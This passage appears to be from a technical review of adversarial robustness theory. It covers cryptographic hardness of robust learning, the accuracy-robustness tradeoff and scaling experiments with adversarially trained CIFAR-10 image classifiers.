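The construction is artificial in that, without the label bit, nobody could learn the task even if there were no adversary. Degwekar and colleagues therefore gave a second example, in which the perturbations themselves create the difficulty. It starts from a random linear code, a set of bit strings in which adding any two members bit by bit (with $1+1=0$) gives another member. One class consists of members of the code, and the other of members with every bit flipped. A learner can work out the code from examples by solving linear equations, then classify unperturbed inputs perfectly and generate new examples of both classes.

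The adversary flips a few randomly chosen bits. Under the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a noisy member of a random code from a random string. Flipping every bit of a random string gives another random string, so noisy members of the second class also look random, and the learner can't tell the classes apart.

Whoever sets up this task can hide a robust classifier in the code. The classifier takes a majority vote of $n$ parity checks, each of which adds up a small, odd number of bits. The sum is even for every member of the code and odd for every flipped member. With $n = 10{,}000$, the strings have 80,000 bits, each check adds up 31 of them, and no bit belongs to more than 31 checks. An adversary who flips 100 bits can change the results of at most 3,100 of the 10,000 checks, so the majority vote is still correct. The learner can compute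 other parity checks from the examples, but a typical one involves about half of the bits, and 100 random flips make its result useless. Finding the short checks would break the LPN assumption.

This example shows more clearly than the others that knowing the data does not guarantee robustness, because even a learner with a perfect generative model of both classes does no better than chance under attack. A variant based on a related assumption, learning with errors (LWE), replaces the bits with numbers and the flips with small shifts of every number, which is closer to an adversary who adjusts pixel brightness.

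### Tasks with no efficient robust classifier

For other tasks, Degwekar and colleagues proved that no efficient robust classifier exists, so even unlimited training compute can't produce one. They replaced the pseudorandom function in the coded task with a function $g$ that no efficient program can compute noticeably better than by guessing. A counting argument shows that such functions exist. A function that assigns 0 or 1 to each string of $n$ bits is a table with $2^n$ entries. There are $2^{2^n}$ such tables but far fewer short programs, so most tables have no short program that even approximates them. A robust classifier could store the whole table, but for 100-bit strings the table would have about $10^{30}$ entries.

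This theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but nobody can generate the examples efficiently either, since that would mean computing $g$. Degwekar and colleagues avoided this problem with a one-way permutation, which is a one-way function that gives every output exactly once. The generating program picks a random string $x$, publishes $f(x)$ and encodes one bit about $x$ that is hard to predict from $f(x)$. Because the program starts from $x$, it never has to invert $f$, as a robust classifier must.

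The LPN task is another example if the adversary is stronger and may flip a tenth of all bits. The hidden parity checks then stop working, and a stronger form of the assumption implies that no efficient classifier succeeds, even one prepared with unlimited time to study the code. A classifier with unlimited computation when classifying would still succeed, because the two classes remain far apart.

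### Why photographs are probably different

All of these tasks were deliberately constructed, and Bubeck and colleagues said the most important open question about their thesis was whether robust learning is also hard for natural distributions. Degwekar and colleagues approached the question from the opposite direction by proving that hard tasks of this kind can always be used to build cryptography. Suppose that a program can efficiently generate examples of two equally common classes, and that some classifier is right on at least 90% of inputs whatever the adversary does. Suppose also that a single efficient attack keeps every efficiently learned classifier at 60% accuracy or less. Then one-way functions, a basic building block of cryptography, exist.

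Roughly, the one-way function takes a class and some random bits, generates an example of that class and applies the attack to it. This is easy to compute. Inverting it would reveal which class the attacked example came from. The attacked example still contains that information, since the robust classifier can extract it, but no efficient learner can. Some of these tasks would also give a weak form of public-key encryption. The sender encodes a secret bit by generating an example of the corresponding class and attacking it, and only someone with the robust classifier can read the bit.

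Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if classifying pictures gave rise to cryptography. They therefore suggest that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm for finding one probably exists but hasn't been discovered yet. This is a judgement of plausibility, not a theorem. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so finding another one in image classification wouldn't contradict anything they know.

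Experiments also suggest that photographs differ from the constructed tasks. In those tasks, efficient learners do no better than chance on attacked inputs, but adversarial training gets CIFAR-10 networks far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories. Computational limits could still keep these networks from reaching 90%, but none of the theorems describes a task where efficient learners can beat chance but can't reach high accuracy.

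The converse also relies on a very strong definition of hardness, in which a single attack must defeat every efficient learner, as erasing the label bit does. Attacks on real image classifiers usually tailor the perturbation to the network, for example by following its gradients. If hardness only means that each learned classifier has some efficient attack of its own, Degwekar and colleagues don't know whether one-way functions follow. They can construct a single attack that works against all classifiers that run within a given time limit, but the attack takes longer to run than the classifiers do, which makes it too slow for the proof. Natural image tasks could therefore be hard to learn robustly in this weaker sense without yielding any cryptography.

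### Where robust learning is efficient

For some simple classes of rules, robust learning takes no more computation than ordinary learning. Lange and Vasilyan proved this for halfspaces, the rules that a linear classifier can represent, in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025). Their proof assumes that the inputs follow a distribution from a broad bell-shaped family that includes the Gaussian, but it allows arbitrary labels. The learner's goal is to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best halfspace's error.

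A halfspace is naturally robust on Gaussian inputs, since a shift of length 0.01 changes its answer on at most 0.8% of them. But the best known algorithm for this problem fits a polynomial and answers with its sign, rather than outputting a halfspace, and polynomials can be fragile. For example, the product of 100 input coordinates changes sign whenever any one of them crosses zero, so a shift of length 0.01 can reverse its sign on about 55% of inputs.

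Lange and Vasilyan changed the algorithm in three ways. First, they constrained the fit so that random noise rarely changes the polynomial's answer. They then converted the polynomial's values into yes-or-no answers, using up to four thresholds in different parts of the input space. Finally, they smoothed the resulting classifier by checking its answers at random points around each input and reversing its answer at that input if too many of the others disagree. An adversary who can perturb inputs within radius $r$ can then change the answer on only a fraction of inputs of order $r+\varepsilon$.

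The running time and the amount of data are both about $d^{1/\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, as they are for the non-robust algorithm. This is polynomial for fixed $\varepsilon$, but at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is roughly $d^{100}$. Known lower bounds suggest that non-robust learning can't do much better here, so the large exponent comes from requiring accuracy with arbitrary labels, not from requiring robustness.

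In general, an untrusted company that trains a classifier can plant backdoors that no efficient test detects. But under a standard complexity assumption, the special structure of Lange and Vasilyan's classifier also lets a user check, for most inputs, that no perturbation of size $r$ changes the answer. Their review of earlier work includes efficient robust learners for halfspaces whose labels contain only random errors, and for rules that require several features to be present.

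Computational hardness can also help the defender. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019), each input carries a digital signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. Adversarial examples still exist, but efficient attackers can't use them because they can't forge the signatures. Garg and colleagues also constructed a task with two labels and no option to reject, where efficient attackers almost never succeed but computationally unlimited ones reduce the classifier to guessing. No one knows whether anything similar is possible for photographs. Two of the same researchers had already proved that computational hardness can't protect a classifier when an input's components are independent and the adversary may replace a small share of them, because an efficient attacker can then find the adversarial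 examples.

### AI-assisted attacks on cryptography in 2026

Several of these hardness results assume that the cryptography they use is secure, and in 2026 AI systems found a series of new attacks on cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a version of the cipher AES with fewer rounds of scrambling. The HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, according to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), so anyone can confirm it by running the code. Neither attack affects the theorems. AES could serve as the pseudorandom function in the coded task, but if someone broke the full cipher, another function could replace it.

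Anthropic's later work on lattices is more relevant, because LWE is a lattice problem. The company posted quantum algorithms for module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that these algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. The LWE task of Degwekar and colleagues also uses random matrices without that extra structure.

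On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said that the US post-quantum standards, some of which are based on lattices, are unaffected. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns other algorithms now in use. Post-quantum encryption replaces methods based on factoring and elliptic curves, so the weaknesses may be in those methods. A fast way to factor large numbers would remove the support for the trapdoor generator.

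| Task | What its hardness rests on | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Classes in hidden directions | A proof without assumptions, for statistical queries only | A fast learner of another kind |
| Trapdoor generator | Quadratic residuosity | Fast factoring |
| Pseudorandom function with a code | The existence of any one-way function | The failure of every candidate |
| Noisy members of a linear code | LPN, or LWE in the variant with numbers | A fast algorithm for that problem |
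| Random function with a code | A proof without assumptions | Nothing |

"Fast" here means polynomial time. An attack that only forces cryptographers to use longer keys does not invalidate the corresponding theorem, though it makes the task easier at any fixed size.

If every candidate one-way function were broken, today's encryption would be insecure, but robust learning would in one sense become easier. A converse result by Degwekar and colleagues implies that no single efficient attack could then defeat all efficient learners on a task that has a robust classifier and whose examples are easy to generate.

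## Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

In the cryptographic tasks, robust classifiers are hard to find or run. On some other tasks, every highly accurate classifier is fragile, so more data and parameters could improve accuracy without making classifiers robust. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that adversarially trained image models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, depending on the benchmark. Researchers disagree about whether such a loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

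### One strong feature and many weak ones

The standard example of an unavoidable conflict comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The task has two equally likely classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p=0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak features, each an independent Gaussian variable with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

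With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations.

Suppose an adversary may shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon=2\eta=0.06$. Shifting all the weak features against the label changes their mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so they look exactly like weak features from the other class. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so the same shift can't change its sign.

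| Classifier | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Best possible combination of all features | 99.95% | 0.6% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with standard error $\delta$ has

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

which is $19\,\delta$ for $p=0.95$. A classifier with 1% standard error therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 4% standard error the limit is 76%, and at 5% it is 95%, which the strong feature achieves on its own.

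The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature is $+1$ but whose weak features look negative. Without an adversary, such an input is a negative example whose strong feature is wrong. After the attack, it is a positive example whose strong feature is right, and examples with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common. A classifier that labels these inputs positive gets the attacked ones right and the ordinary ones wrong, so each percentage point of standard error adds at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

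Unlimited data doesn't help, because the bound holds even for a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution. Ordinary training can also produce a fragile classifier when a robust one is available. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak features are slightly stronger, a common linear method, the support vector machine, reaches over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training on the same distribution produces a classifier that ignores the weak features and reaches 95% on both measures.

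Whether accuracy and robustness conflict depends on the size of the perturbation. If the adversary can shift features by only 0.01, the average of the weak features keeps a mean of $0.02y$ and is right 97.7% of the time under attack, more often than the strong feature. In the two-cloud task of Schmidt and colleagues, the adversary could cancel only part of the typical coordinate's signal, so enough data made a classifier both accurate and robust. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes a similar threshold in a simple model of adversarial training. When a feature's mean is smaller than $\varepsilon$, adding hard training examples raises standard accuracy on new hard examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

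Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training put weight only on pixels above a certain correlation. Ordinary training on just a few of the most predictive pixels produced an even more robust classifier than adversarial training did. Including more pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

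### Errors near the decision boundary

An attack can succeed on an input that the classifier would otherwise get right only if the input lies close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used this to split robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{standard error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

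The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% standard accuracy and 0.8% robust accuracy has a standard error of 4.8% and a boundary error of 94.4%. Even if scaling removed all its standard error, the network could remain almost as easy to fool.

Zhang and colleagues turned the split into a training method called TRADES. For a classifier that answers according to the sign of a score $f(X)$, it minimizes

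$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{X' \in B(X,\varepsilon)} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where $\phi$ is a penalty that falls as its argument rises. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary inputs. The second rewards answers that stay the same under perturbation, whether or not they are correct. The developer chooses $\lambda$, and a smaller value puts more weight on stability.

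In an extreme case, the two parts of the error conflict completely. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between positive and negative in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A perfect classifier has no standard error, but every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% standard error and 50% robust error. Zhang and colleagues count the original label as correct even after the adversary moves the input into a different stripe. If the correct label changed with the input, the perfect classifier would have no robust error.

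### Robustness to different kinds of perturbation

Robustness to one kind of perturbation can also rule out robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for the same task with one strong feature and many weak ones. They added a second adversary, which can change the features by a total of at most 2. This adversary flips the strong feature's sign by applying the entire change to that feature. The same total change applied to the weak features would move their average by only 0.0002. The strong feature is therefore robust against the first adversary but useless against the second, and the opposite is true of the weak features.

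No classifier can do well against both adversaries. A positive example after the first attack looks exactly like a negative example after the second, since in both cases the strong feature is $+1$ with probability 95% and the weak features look negative. Any answer is therefore wrong for one of the two, so the classifier's error rates against the two adversaries average at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

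Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for small rotations and translations of an image. If these transformations can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, hiding it among the weak features, the average error is at least 50% minus a term of order $1/\sqrt N$. An adversary who can combine a partial brightness shift with a small rotation can be stronger than one who must choose between them.

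In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, the conflict was milder. Networks trained against several attacks at once usually had 5 to 10 percentage points more error than networks trained against each attack separately. The exception was a network trained on handwritten digits against three kinds of pixel change. It seemed robust until attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of this failure to the training, which had made the network's gradients less useful to attackers. Robustness to different attacks can also conflict in language models, according to the review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). A model that still works when individual tokens are substituted may fail on paraphrases, and a defence against one class of attack sometimes makes others more effective.

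### How far apart image classes are

A classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between images with different labels in four datasets. They defined distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If images with different labels are always at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier can assign each input to the nearest class. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ then never brings an image closer to the wrong class than to the right one.

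| Dataset | Usual $\varepsilon$ | Closest training images with different labels | Distance divided by $2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

These figures exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. Yang and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict in image classification. They noted that the classes in the example of Tsipras and colleagues overlap, and that its theorem requires perturbations that are unusually large compared with the separation between the classes.

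Measuring the separation between classes in a sample can't rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness. If someone drew 50,000 examples from the task in Tsipras and colleagues, every pair with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one weak feature, because two independent examples with thousands of coordinates nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them. That difference is over 60 times the perturbation of 0.06, so the dataset would easily pass the separation test, even though no classifier for the task is both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns the whole distribution and that their measurements cover only samples from it.

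The behavior of their networks is better evidence. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, and about 93% when they were attacked. On new images, it classified 83.5% correctly, and 43.5% under attack. The network was therefore large enough to be both accurate and robust on the 50,000 training images, but neither property carried over fully to new ones. Dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gaps between training and new images in both standard and robust accuracy, but did not raise this network's robust accuracy on new images. On images of house numbers, dropout raised the standard accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

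Even if the classes are well separated, learning a robust classifier can take far more data than learning an accurate one, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved. It can also take an exponentially large network, as Li, Jin and colleagues proved.

### A conflict that comes from too little data

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy even when a perfect robust solution exists and every training label is correct. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Suppose the input has three coordinates, and the true weights of the first two are 1 and 0. The only training example is $(0,0,1)$, which determines only the third weight. A learner that prefers the smallest weights consistent with this example sets the first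 two to 0.

Suppose the learner also sees the example $(1,1,0)$ with its correct target, 1. This example stands in for the perturbed inputs that adversarial training adds. To fit it with the smallest weights, the learner sets the first two to ½ each. The error in the first weight shrinks from 1 to ½, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by ½. If the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to $0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75$. The predictions get worse, even though the new example is correct, because the learner has too little data to determine both weights. With enough examples to determine every weight, the problem disappears.

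Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced standard accuracy less as they enlarged the training set. Tsipras and colleagues had observed nearly the opposite. Adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy when data was scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, and reduced it as data became plentiful. The two trends could be different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite concurrent theoretical work by Min and colleagues, in which the drop in accuracy first grows with more data and then vanishes if the adversary is weak. If the adversary is strong enough to change the true answer, the drop remains even with infinite data.

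Unlabeled data can also help. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that self-training with a robust loss removes the conflict in linear regression if the targets contain no noise and unlabeled data is unlimited. The resulting model's standard error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its standard error. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabeled images. The table applies Zhang and colleagues' split to these results. The last two columns are lower bounds because a 20-step attack may miss some adversarial examples.

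| Training on CIFAR-10 | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Adversarial training | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% |
| TRADES | 16.0% | 28.6% | 44.6% |
| Adversarial training with unlabeled pictures | 8.2% | 33.3% | 41.5% |
| TRADES with unlabeled pictures | 10.3% | 26.6% | 36.9% |

For both methods, the extra pictures reduced standard error and boundary error together, which supports the finite-data explanation. But ordinary self-training with the same pictures has a standard error of 3.6%, which is still 4.6 to 6.7 points lower than with robust training. For rotations of up to 30 degrees and small translations, robust training raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%, even without extra pictures. Rotated pictures are realistic examples of their class, so a network trained on them also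 learns something about ordinary pictures.

### The dispute over the definition

Part of the conflict may come from the loss used in adversarial training. Suppose 90% of people would call a blurry picture a cat, but only 70% would after a small change. The usual robust loss rewards a model for reporting 90% in both cases, so a model that reports the true probabilities is not optimal. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argued that this makes models too smooth. Their alternative loss compares the model's output on each perturbed input with the true probabilities for that input, so reporting the true probabilities is optimal.

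Nobody knows these probabilities for real pictures, so Pang and colleagues derived an approximation, which amounts to using squared error in existing methods. With a million generated training images, this change raised a CIFAR-10 network's standard accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6%, while its robust accuracy stayed at about 61%. In the same setting, they reduced the weight of TRADES's stability term by two thirds. Standard accuracy rose by 2.6 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so with a large network and plenty of data, some of the loss in standard accuracy was avoidable.

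The new loss doesn't change how researchers measure robust error. Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely label stays the same throughout the perturbation set. Under that assumption, both definitions count the same mistakes. The assumption fails in the two examples where the conflict is provable. In the striped task, the label changes within $\varepsilon$ of every input, and in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack usually makes the other class more likely. If we judge answers only by the perturbed input, the most accurate classifier is right to change its answer, and the conflict disappears. But this doesn't help someone under attack, because a spam message is still spam after its sender disguises it. Pang and colleagues also accept that a conflict remains in practice when data is limited.

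### Results from 2026

Recent theory helps to distinguish conflicts caused by a restricted model from those caused by the task. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, build on Nakkiran's proposal that robustness conflicts with simplicity. In Nakkiran's example, linear classifiers can't be both accurate and robust, but more complex ones can. Morris and colleagues allow any classifier and bound the distance between the most robust decision boundary and the most accurate one. The distance is at most of order $\varepsilon$ if the accurate boundary is smooth, and at most of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners. The result requires the probabilities of the two classes to vary continuously and to cross at a clear rate at the boundary.

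For small perturbations, a sufficiently flexible classifier needs to move its boundary only slightly. But the constant in front of $\varepsilon$ can grow in proportion to the dimension $d$, so the guarantee may be weak for inputs with thousands of coordinates. The version for finite data also needs about $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 10 dimensions, that is at least $10^{15}$ examples. The bound in the example of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the example as a limitation of linear classifiers.

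In the simplified transformers that Kumano studied, accuracy and robustness can conflict even with unlimited data. When the informative coordinates have at least two different noise levels, ordinary pretraining never reaches the best robust error, and adversarial pretraining leaves a fixed amount of excess standard error. When all informative coordinates are equally noisy, adversarial pretraining with unlimited data does not reduce standard accuracy.

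### Which conflicts scale could remove

| Source of the conflict | What could remove it |
|---|---|
| The model is too simple to represent an accurate and robust classifier | More parameters |
| Adversarial training has too few examples | More data, much of it unlabeled |
| The loss makes the model too smooth | A different loss |
| The adversary can reverse features that the most accurate classifier needs | A smaller perturbation set or more informative inputs |
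| Two kinds of perturbation reverse different features | A smaller perturbation set or more informative inputs |

Scale can remove the first two conflicts in principle, although the amount required may be impractical. It can't remove the last two, because they exist even when the classifier has unlimited parameters and the distribution is known exactly. Ordinary scaling could make the fourth more visible, because a larger model with more data can detect weaker features, and each feature it uses may add a little accuracy that an adversary can reverse.

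How much this matters for photographs depends on the accuracy of the best robust classifier, which corresponds to the strong feature's 95%. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that this accuracy is high, because people classify photographs accurately and an invisible change, by definition, doesn't alter what they see. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier noted that models are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle features that people ignore. If both are right, the unavoidable conflict affects only the last few points of accuracy, so it can't explain why adversarially trained networks fail on so many attacked pictures that people still recognize. The conflict doesn't arise in Go, because a perfect player can't be exploited.

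## Scaling experiments on image classifiers

Experiments can measure how quickly robustness improves with scale, although the theorems don't establish how much data or how many parameters a robust classifier of photographs would need. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network adversarially on CIFAR-10. It fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but on new images its standard accuracy was about 87% and its robust accuracy was only 47%, which was the best published robust accuracy at the time.

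Schmidt and colleagues tested whether more images would help by training networks on random subsets of three datasets, with each larger subset containing the smaller ones. For every subset size and attack strength, they recorded the best result across several network sizes and training attacks. Reaching a given accuracy always took significantly more images under attack than without one. The evidence was clearest on a set of more than 600,000 house-number images, where standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. CIFAR-10 was too small to show where robust accuracy would level off.

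### A scaling law for adversarial training

Image generators later let researchers train on far more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained eight WideResNets, a common type of image network, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. Each network trained on 5 million to 100 million generated images and saw nearly all of them only once. They trained with TRADES against a 10-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Because of these attacks, each training step took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

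The images came from seven versions of the generators. Bartoldson and colleagues measured their quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is 0 when generated images are statistically indistinguishable from real ones. It ranged from 35.5 for the worst images to 1.65 for the best. For $N$ parameters, $D$ images and an FID of $q$, their main fit predicts a test loss of

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}.$$

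This is the TRADES loss, which reflects performance on both ordinary and attacked images. More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second. The last term is the minimum loss, which only better images can lower.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeats. For images with an FID of 1.65, the formula predicts a loss of 0.70, of which 0.06 comes from the limited number of parameters, 0.08 from the limited number of images and 0.56 from the floor. A straight line fitted to their results converts that loss to about 74% robust accuracy. The network reached 73.7% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and 93.7% standard accuracy. According to the same formula, unlimited parameters and images of this quality would raise robust accuracy only to about 84%, and perfect images would raise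 the limit to about 90%.

Progress towards that limit would be slow. Under the formula, compute is best used by increasing parameters and images at roughly the same rate, and halving the part of the loss above the floor then takes about 370 times as much training compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching people would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with perfect images. That is several hundred million times the compute of their best run, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. Split optimally, this compute would train a network with about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images.

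The predicted plateau depends on the type of curve fitted. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simple power law, which has no floor, to networks trained on images with an FID of 1.76. At $10^{25}$ operations it predicts a loss of 0.50, below the floor of 0.56 that the main formula gives for these images. They describe the results of their different fits as similar, but these two curves differ in whether the loss has a limit. A later fit with a more complicated formula had a floor of 0.55.

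The fitted loss also falls more slowly with added data than the general theorems might suggest. In the slower case of Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound, four times as much data halves the excess robust error, whereas here it takes about 20 times as many images to halve the data term. This doesn't contradict the bound, which applies to a different learner and measures error instead of loss. The bound also may not be informative for networks this large until they have far more training data.

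Bubeck and Sellke's universal law probably has little bearing on these networks, because it applies only to models that memorize noise in their training labels. A network trained on each image only once has little opportunity to do so.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether the plateau might be due to the attacked images themselves. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including those it misclassified without an attack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images and later the originals. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions.

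On average, the three people classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Assuming they would also have been right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would have been 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. The estimate that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their labels is based on this figure.

Bartoldson and colleagues found fewer such images with a stricter count. They added GPT-4 as a fourth judge and counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images, or 7.3% of the full test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, one attacked picture of a horse looked like a dog. In the other invalid images, people could not clearly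 see any object.

| | All attacked images | Invalid images removed |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.7% | 79.5% |
| Average person, assuming no errors where the network was right | 90.5% | 96.5% |

Removing the invalid images still leaves a gap of 17 points. The comparison favours people, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network, not the three judges. The exact percentages are uncertain because the judges were colleagues who knew CIFAR-10 and had helped with the research. But the altered pictures are good evidence that perfect robust accuracy is impossible with this perturbation set at any scale.

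This result also weakens two arguments that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found that training images with different labels always differed by much more than twice the usual perturbation. But a permitted perturbation can make some images look like another class, even though no training image of that class is nearby. Raghunathan and colleagues argued from human vision and assumed that the changes are invisible, but on CIFAR-10's tiny images a change of 8 brightness levels sometimes alters what people see.

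### How the record rose

The 73.7% network still ranks first on the CIFAR-10 list of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack and records a lower score when a stronger attack produces one. MeanSparse, a modification of the same network, scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under an attack adapted to it. An ordinary network with 94.8% standard accuracy ranks last, with 0.0% robust accuracy.

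Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a higher result that is not on the leaderboard in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, reached 95.8% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75.0% under AutoAttack, only 1.3 points above the leaderboard's best. On CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images but 100 categories, their best robust accuracy was 44.1%, compared with 42.7% for the leader on RobustBench.

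Most of the rise in robust accuracy since 2018 seems to have required more training images. Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.0% under AutoAttack. Later models that list neither extra nor generated training images reach about 58%, and all scores above 70% come from models that used generated images. Without such images, basic adversarial training still gives results close to 2018's. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a network trained this way had 87.6% standard accuracy and about 48% robust accuracy under the strongest tests. A smaller network in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reached 50.5% under AutoAttack with a faster training method.

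Leaderboard entries differ in many ways besides data, but an experiment by Wu, Song and colleagues varied only the mixture of training images. Their smaller transformer reached 56.9% robust accuracy when trained on real CIFAR-10 images alone and 73.8% when 90% of its training images were generated. Standard accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 77.2% to 94.4%. This supports the explanation that finite data causes much of the apparent conflict between standard and robust accuracy. It also supports the result of Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need many more examples, but it doesn't confirm their two-cloud formula, which predicted that robust learning on CIFAR-10 would need hardly any extra data.

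More parameters helped less when data was the limiting factor. The previous leaderboard record of its type was 70.7% robust accuracy, set by a WideResNet with 267 million parameters. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.6% with a 79-million-parameter network trained on more images.

### Whether robustness keeps pace with accuracy

The table compares how quickly standard and robust error fall in these experiments. It shows each error before and after an increase in scale, and the ratio of robust to standard error.

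| Increase in scale | Standard error | Robust error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer, from real images only to 90% generated images | 22.8% → 5.6% | 43.2% → 26.2% | 1.9 → 4.7 |
| Smaller transformer, three times as much training | 5.7% → 5.1% | 28.7% → 27.5% | 5.1 → 5.4 |
| From the smaller to the larger transformer | 5.7% → 5.3% | 28.7% → 27.8% | 5.1 → 5.3 |
| Larger transformer and five times as much training | 5.7% → 4.2% | 28.7% → 25.0% | 5.1 → 5.9 |
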